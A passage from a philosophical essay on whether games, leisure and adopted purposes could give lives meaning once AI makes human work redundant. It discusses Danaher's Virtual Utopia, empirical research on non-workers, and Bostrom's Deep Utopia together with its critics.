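The third argument defends idleness. Kant thought people had a duty not to waste their talents, and many later philosophers have agreed that a free person needs goals and discipline. Danaher answers with Brian O'Connor's argument that idle people may be freer than busy ones. They don't have to meet the expectations of employers and customers, and they are harder to manipulate through a need for money or status. Idleness also implies its own idea of a good life, in which people do things for their own sake and not because someone demands it.

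O'Connor makes a good case that idleness is not a vice, but that view is hard to reconcile with the argument from craft, because nobody masters chess by being idle. Danaher can say that some people would choose discipline and others rest, but then only those who chose discipline would get the goods he promised in his first argument.

### Is a life of games impoverished?

In 2017 Danaher thought that a life without contributions to truth or goodness would be poorer, but he later became more optimistic. His *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life* measures virtual lives against a standard that combines Wolf's concern with fulfillment and Metz's trio of the good, the true and the beautiful. Players can be kind to one another and develop virtues, come to understand a game deeply, and perform beautifully. He points out that great athletes and actors spend much of their lives in made-up settings,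 yet nobody thinks their lives are meaningless.

Wolf's theory fits fairly well with living by games. She accepts basketball as a source of meaning, and chess seems no worse, though it is hard to say how much of a life someone could justify devoting to it.

Metz's theory gives much less support to a life of games. A deep understanding of chess openings explains almost nothing outside chess, so it looks more like a theory of personal advertisements than like Darwin's theory of evolution. The triviality condition adds to the problem, because an activity that serves no larger purpose is unlikely to engage a fundamental condition of human existence. On Metz's view, most of the meaning in Danaher's utopia would come from love and friendship rather than from games.

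Danaher has several replies to the charge of impoverishment. One is that human goods are too varied to rank, since pursuing knowledge often takes time away from people's families. He also repeats Suits's point that people could play all day only if they had already got rid of poverty and suffering, which sounds close to the best possible world. Such a world would be good, but the lives in it might still lack meaning, because people in a rich and peaceful society can feel they have nothing worth doing.

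Danaher also replies that people may have a moral duty to step aside when machines do a job better. If self-driving cars are safer, a person who insists on driving puts others at risk for her own satisfaction. He expects the same to become true in many other fields. He is right about surgery and driving, where a worse performance can kill someone, but a mathematician who looks for a proof that a machine could find faster harms nobody. Even where the duty exists, it doesn't make the loss smaller, because people sometimes have a duty to give up things that matter a great deal to them.

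The experience machine objection is weaker against Danaher's utopia because its players know what they are doing, can leave when they like, and deal with other real people. He is more concerned that people who can rewrite every rule of their world may find it hard to take any rule seriously. He answers that they would still have bodies and that some moral rules would still bind them.

Other critics object to the simulations themselves. In *Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life*, Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter (2023) argue that the Virtual Utopia would add to environmental damage, make relationships depend on technology, and cut people off further from the natural world. They draw on *buen vivir* ("good living"), a Latin American philosophy with indigenous roots that stresses community and harmony with nature. Michael Pitts, reviewing Danaher's book, adds that Danaher doesn't properly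 explain how to stop the owners of such simulations from exploiting the people inside them. These are good objections to life in a commercial simulation, but they hardly apply to a chess club or a football league, which would fit Danaher's definition equally well.

### Can people simply switch?

Even if games can make a life meaningful, they may not do so for a person who has just lost her job. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) names Danaher among those who respond to fears about unemployment by pointing to better sources of meaning elsewhere. Scripter argues that this response ignores how "thick" meaning is. People build up their relation to a source of meaning over many years, until it becomes part of who they are.

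Scripter draws on Bernard Williams's idea of a ground project, an undertaking that gives someone a reason to go on living. Long-haul driving may be such a project for a trucker who loves life on the road. If self-driving lorries replace truckers within a few years, he suddenly loses his job (a "meaning whack", in Scripter's terms) and the whole occupation disappears (a "meaning wipe"), so he can't just find another firm. He didn't build his life around chess, however wonderful a game it may be. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem, because a source of meaning can exist and still be out of a particular person's reach. The problem is worse while most people have jobs, since those without one tend to see themselves as failures.

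Danaher told The Irish Times that games and fiction are products of human culture and that nobody can separate them from its history. That is true of chess, which is many centuries old, but Scripter's point concerns the history of the individual, and the trucker may have no history with chess.

Scripter limits this objection, however, to the transition, when many people are losing work and many others still have it. He grants that later generations might find plenty of meaning without jobs, and that people can form new identities, though some never manage it. So he has shown that the loss may be permanent for some people and that a basic income would not make up for it, but not that a life of games would be a bad life for someone who grew up with it.

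### What happens to people who don't work

How often people recover is an empirical question, and Danaher cites trials of basic income in which people given money without conditions invested in themselves and their families rather than becoming idle. These trials are weak support for his utopia because the participants still lived in an economy that needed workers, so the trials mostly tested whether extra money makes people give up. Danaher admits that nobody can yet run the exact experiment needed.

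*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares research on several groups of people who don't work, don't need to, or have unusually secure jobs. The team searched for relevant studies in psychology, economics and sociology, but did not follow a single systematic protocol. They gave priority to meta-analyses, studies that follow people over time, and natural experiments such as factory closures. They left out basic income trials, partly because the participants generally don't meet the criterion of not working or not needing to work.

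| Group | Main findings | Difference from a post-work world |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Life satisfaction and mental health fall, though daily mood may not. After plant closures in Denmark, mortality was 79% higher in the year of the job loss and still 11% higher 20 years later. | They want work and can't find it. |
| Lottery winners | Between 85% and 89% keep working, in both the United States and Sweden. | The people around them still have jobs. |
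| Retirees | Over 90% in large US surveys are satisfied with life. In one study about 70% changed little on retiring, 25% dipped and recovered, and 5% improved. | Most have finished a career, and society approves of their leisure. |
| Citizens of Gulf states | Public employees in Arab countries report more happiness than private ones. | They have jobs, often with high pay and light duties. |
| Mothers at home | Those who would rather have a job fare worst. | Most depend on a partner's income. |

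The lottery winners are a problem for the opportunity cost thesis. Most kept working even though they could afford to stop, but many took long breaks or cut their hours. They may simply not have wanted to be the only people they knew with nothing to do during the week.

The evidence on retirees is more encouraging. The study that sorted them into three patterns found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently, which suggests that many people can lose a job they have held for decades and recover. But the samples included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring. And the 20–30% of retirees who feel they were forced out, a group that would include Scripter's trucker, do worse, more like the unemployed.

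Chan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to choice and social norms. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and officially retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. British research found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or neighbours are also out of work. Both findings support Hauskeller's suggestion that joblessness would be easier to bear if everyone shared it, and both fit Scripter's warning about the years before that happens.

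Chan and colleagues say the main limit of their evidence is that it comes from societies built around work. The evidence also tells us little about meaning, because most of the studies measure how satisfied or healthy people are, and Wolf's Sisyphus Fulfilled would score very well on satisfaction. Some studies measure purpose in life, which is closer to meaning. Retirement lowers it slightly on average, though people who leave exhausting jobs with little autonomy often gain a sense of purpose. But these measures are also reports of how people feel, so they can't show whether what people do is worth doing.

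Retirement also speeds up cognitive decline, which is a reason to prefer Danaher's craftsperson to his idler. Volunteering seems to help with both purpose and cognition, and an hour or two a week may be enough. But volunteering usually meets a real need, so it is not a game in Danaher's sense, and machines might take it over too. Hobbies are closer to his games. Studies link them to less depression and healthier ageing, though healthier people may also be more likely to take up a hobby.

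## Bostrom's solved world: what purpose remains when nothing needs doing

The players in Danaher's Virtual Utopia still have to practise to get better at chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a future in which they wouldn't need to. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* was about how advanced AI could go wrong, and *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would live for if it went right. Most of the book is a week of lectures by an older, fictional Bostrom, and a dean stops the last one before he can reveal the meaning of life. Bostrom considers many answers but commits to few. In *The path to utopia* (2024), on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said he wasn't trying to sell a utopia.

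Bostrom's solved world rests on three assumptions. Technology is mature, meaning that people control nature about as fully as anyone ever could. Society is well governed. Human nature is malleable, so people can change their own bodies, abilities and feelings at will, a power he calls autopotency. He leaves aside how to get there without losing control of AI or misusing it. He thinks those problems deserve most of our attention, but somebody should also ask what happens afterwards.

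Some things would stay scarce even in a solved world. For example, two billionaires can't both own the world's longest yacht. But Bostrom points out that wanting a longer yacht wouldn't give anyone a reason to go back to work, because machines would do any job better and more cheaply.

### When leisure loses its point too

Bostrom calls the loss of jobs in a post-work society shallow redundancy. He thinks a good leisure culture could deal with it, one in which schools taught children to enjoy and appreciate things rather than to be useful. A post-instrumental condition goes further and brings what he calls deep redundancy, in which human effort is not needed for any practical purpose, including self-improvement.

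Exercise shows the difference between a post-work society and a post-instrumental one. In a post-work society, a woman who no longer has a job would have good reasons to take up running, since nobody else can get fit for her. In a post-instrumental world, according to Matthew Hammerton's review *Deep Utopia* (2024), tiny robots could condition her body while she slept, so running would do nothing for her health. If she ran to clear her head, she could alter her mood directly, and if she simply enjoyed it, a brain implant could give her the same enjoyment on the sofa. She could still run for its own sake, but she might wonder how much that had ever been her reason for running.

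Bostrom thinks AI could also remove the practical need for parents to raise their own children. If an AI were a better parent in every respect, he writes, you would be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". He compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. He worries that without those needs, people might turn into contented "pleasure blobs".

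### Five defences

In Anthony Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, an interview in The Independent, Bostrom offers what he calls five rings of defence against this. The first is pleasure. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress, whereas mature technology could provide far greater pleasure with no harm afterwards. He told Clearer Thinking that pleasure "might ultimately be the most important single thing" in utopia. It may be the most important thing for well-being, but pleasure alone won't give a life meaning on any theory under which the life of Wolf's Sisyphus Fulfilled lacks something.

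So Bostrom adds "experience texture", the content that comes with the pleasure. People could enjoy contemplating beauty, understanding deep truths or admiring goodness, with minds much better at all three than ours. Some traditional pictures of heaven are like this. Such a life would still not satisfy Wolf, who thinks meaning requires active engagement.

The next two defences involve activity. People could do autotelic things, things they do for their own sake, such as painting or talking with friends. They could also adopt artificial purposes, which are goals taken up in order to have something to strive for. Bostrom's example is golf, and his idea is very close to Suits's definition of a game. In a solved world, the rules of golf would also have to forbid asking an AI for help.

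These four defences work however capable machines become, because none of them depends on a person being better than a machine at anything. But they don't help someone who wants to be needed, for whom Bostrom offers a fifth defence. He calls it sociocultural entanglement, meaning the ties to other people and to traditions that can give a particular person a reason to act.

### Why boredom is the easy part

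People often object that utopia would be boring. Bostrom separates this complaint from several others, because a solved world would affect each value differently:

| Value | What it involves | Prospects in a solved world |
|---|---|---|
| Not being bored | A feeling | Excellent, because people could switch boredom off |
| Interestingness | Whether life really is interesting, whatever anyone feels | Mixed, because variety is plentiful but important discoveries may run out |
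| Fulfillment | Using one's potential | Good, because people would have far greater powers to use |
| Richness | Varied events in which one takes an active part | Good, because AI could design them |
| Purpose | A worthwhile goal of some size that takes effort and suits one's abilities | Doubtful, because there would nearly always be a shortcut |

Fulfillment here is not the feeling that Wolf calls by the same name.

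Interestingness is the hardest of these to judge. Someone who had switched off boredom might be enthralled by a blank wall, but that would not make the wall more interesting. Discovery is a better test, but superintelligent machines might soon discover everything important. In Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom suggests that ignorance might become scarce, and that people with very long lives might save some mysteries for later, like bottles of rare champagne.

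How much this matters depends on what counts as a discovery. If a discovery has to be important and new to everyone, most people alive today never make one, and their lives still seem worth living. If it only has to be new to the person making it, there is plenty left to learn. Bostrom tells his imaginary students that babies learn faster than anyone, and that they themselves will never again find anything as interesting as their first toy xylophone. Some good things hardly lose value with repetition. He thinks a cup of tea on your 200th birthday may be worth as much as one you drank a century earlier.

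### What only you can do

A natural purpose is one that circumstances already give a person reason to pursue. Bostrom thinks a solved world would still contain some. In his simple example, Ann wants Ben to have what he wants, and Ben wants Ann to learn the violin without a machine's help. Ann therefore has a reason to practise, and nobody else can do it for her.

Bostrom admits that this example is "a bit hokey", but thinks subtler versions are common. A community that built robots to perform its rituals would not have kept its traditions going. Parents want a drawing by their own child, even if an AI could draw a better one. Likewise, a man who has promised to sit with a dying friend doesn't keep his word by sending a robot, however good its company. Even some jobs might survive because customers want a human being. Bostrom mentions priests, prostitutes and politicians.

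Parenting is more complicated. Bostrom told Bi that something would be lost if a superior robot replaced a parent, even if the child never noticed, because a relationship between two particular people would end. This is consistent with his remark about DIY parenting, since an AI might be better at every task a parent does and the child might still lose something without her own father. The father then has to weigh that loss against the harm of his clumsier care, and Bostrom gives no rule for doing so.

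Bostrom suspects that there are many more such reasons, which he calls quiet values. They include honouring one's ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. People overlook them now because hunger and injustice are more urgent.

But most of these purposes depend on what other people happen to want. Bostrom expects that AI companions could become as charming as the best human friends, and he wonders whether many people's dislike of this idea is only a habit of their generation. If Ben comes to prefer his AI companion, Ann may lose her reason to practise. In a world where people can edit their desires, he could also stop wanting her to play. The dead can't change their minds, so a grandmother's last request may give purpose for longer than a living friend's wish.

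### A purpose from beyond ordinary life

Bostrom treats meaning as more than purpose. On his account, which he sums up as "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", a purpose is the meaning of a person's life if it meets three conditions. It must encompass her life as a whole, she must have strong reason to embrace it, and that reason must come from outside her "mundane existence". A nun's service to God would qualify if God exists, but golf would not, however much of a person's time it filled, because nothing beyond her ordinary life gives her a reason to play it. Artificial purposes can therefore give people something to strive for in a solved world, but not meaning in Bostrom's sense.

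Wolf allows for meaning in everyday life more readily than Bostrom does, because she thinks a person can find it in several things she loves without a single purpose uniting them. Wolf also requires love, whereas Bostrom's conditions mention only reasons. Metz lets meaning come in small amounts from many sources. Bostrom's conditions seem too strict for many admirable lives, such as that of a good doctor who also loves her family and has never had an overall purpose.

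Bostrom's account is more lenient about results. Metz's theory requires people to be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value, and Hammerton reports that Bostrom concedes they can't do this if human effort is redundant. Bostrom replies that they could still be virtuous and love the good things around them, and he asks why this isn't enough. On his own theory it could be, since someone might devote her whole life to loving and honouring what is good without making any more of it, much as contemplative monks already do.

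Metz could probably agree with Bostrom in part, because respecting a fundamental condition also contributes to meaning on Metz's theory. But Metz denies that being glad about good things is enough for great meaning. Hammerton complains that Bostrom doesn't defend his theory against such rivals. This is a fair criticism, since Bostrom's optimism about meaning depends on that theory.

Bostrom suggests that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning. Hammerton also rightly objects that we can't know whether they would without some way of weighing one kind of value against another, which Bostrom doesn't provide. Hammerton expects many readers to doubt that deep redundancy deserves so much attention now, but this objection is less serious. Bostrom calls his thought experiment a "philosophical particle accelerator" because extreme conditions show what our values are made of,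 and the case of the runner does that even if nobody ever builds the robots.

### Is an adopted purpose hollow?

In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander reads Bostrom as answering people with stricter and stricter standards for what counts as cheating. Those who reject artificial bliss can appreciate art, and those who want a risk of failure can climb Everest without technological help. For those who insist on making a difference to somebody, another person could pledge to be sad unless they climb it. Alexander finds this last idea "a little gimmicky".

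A worse problem is that the climber is trying to prevent a sadness that the other person took on only to give him something to do. If both dropped the arrangement, they would lose nothing except the purpose itself. Natural purposes are more convincing when they don't begin with somebody's need for a purpose. A grandmother who asks her family to remember her, for example, wants to be remembered and isn't trying to keep them busy.

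Golf doesn't have this problem, because the golfer isn't pretending that anyone needs the ball in the hole. She adopts the goal so that she can play, and playing well may be worthwhile in itself. An artificial purpose becomes hollow when the activity has no value of its own, so that any other goal would do equally well.

Alexander also has doubts about sport. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would eventually lift, and competitions would reveal little. If bodies could be redesigned, it would be hard even to define an unfair advantage. This would spoil sport more for spectators than for participants. Most marathon runners already know they won't win, and many have a good idea of their finishing time.

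Alexander's doubts about religion are more damaging. Superintelligent minds might work out which religion is true. If they found that none is, Bostrom would lose the clearest source of a purpose beyond ordinary life. Alexander also thinks that if they proved one true, going to church would be like doing one's taxes. This worry is weaker, because many believers already feel certain and don't experience worship that way.

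Alexander's favorite part of the book is a brief suggestion of utopia-free zones, where no technology would rescue a climber who fell. The danger there would be real, but people would have chosen it, so the climb would still be an artificial purpose. He mentions in passing that somebody would have to decide whether such zones should be legal. That decision is a more promising source of natural purpose, because people might reasonably want to make it themselves even if an AI could give better advice.

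Alexander also complains that Bostrom never tells a story set in utopia, and he isn't sure he could write one himself about lives that looked happy and meaningful. Bostrom's answer, as summarized in ToSummarise.com's *New Book Summary*, is that we want good lives rather than dramatic stories. A happy marriage, for example, can also be hard to write a novel about.

### Who would live in a solved world?

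The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that Bostrom's solved world wouldn't stay solved. Once some AI systems can copy themselves and pass on their traits, the lineages that reproduce fastest will spread until they run short of energy and space, however much of the universe they can reach. Someone who wanted to turn a mountain into candy, for example, would have to compete with ten thousand superintelligences that wanted it for something else. Schwitzgebel thinks this would leave plenty to strive for, though he also expects a lot of cooperation.

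Bostrom's solved world would need very good government to prevent this, which he assumes without explaining how it would work. A *Book review* on the Bayesian Investor blog similarly complains that he raises the danger of population growth eating up everyone's wealth but says too little about it. Still, competition would give purpose mainly to the competitors. Ordinary people could have a great deal at stake in a struggle between superintelligences but nothing useful to contribute.

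The Bayesian Investor review also says that Bostrom relies too much on the values of his own culture, and Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* calls it odd that he considers only humans, when most of such a world's inhabitants would probably be something else. They are right that beings very different from us might not share our worries about purpose. But people alive now have to decide whether to steer towards such a future, and they can judge it only by values they have or could come to accept. Bostrom's advice to ask about the best trajectory rather than the best final state leaves room for those values to change.

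The Bayesian Investor review adds that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and calls this a stronger argument than Bostrom's main ones. The argument would be stronger if those cultures are right that the attachment is a mistake. Otherwise, learning not to want a purpose would be like the drug in Sisyphus's veins, which stopped him from minding his task without improving it.

### Work, and meaning here and now

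Miloš Agatonović (2025) objects that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and value are tied to work, through which people have traditionally realised themselves. If "work" means a job, this is too strong, because children and retired people can have meaningful lives without one. If it means any effort to change the world for the better, the claim is much more plausible, but Bostrom hasn't overlooked it, since deep redundancy is the loss of that kind of work. Agatonović could still say that Bostrom's replacements for work aren't good enough, and he may be right about someone who wants to be useful to strangers.

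David Chapman, who writes about meaning and nihilism, takes nearly the opposite view in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (2026). A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts disaster. Chapman says work is meaningful only for a minority, and that many of the rest enjoy their coworkers' company but not the tasks. After AI took over the tasks, people could still enjoy each other's company in a much improved kind of village life. Some meanings would disappear, but he says this happens all the time and new ones replace them.

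Chapman also rejects the kind of meaning Bostrom describes. He argues that people who look for eternal or cosmic meaning come to see ordinary meanings as inadequate. They would do better to stop searching, in his view, because meaning is "only ever right here and right now". He regards hope for the future as a way of avoiding the present, and would even be glad to lose that hope.

This is a useful correction to Bostrom's third condition, since a father who enjoys reading to his daughter doesn't need a reason from beyond ordinary life. But when he teaches her to read for herself, he is looking forward to something, and it would be odd to call that an escape from the present. Many ordinary activities are also meaningful because somebody needs help. Taking soup to a sick neighbour is part of life here and now, but it is possible only while neighbours still get sick. Chapman's villagers would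 keep their friendships and festivals, but they would have far fewer chances to help one another.
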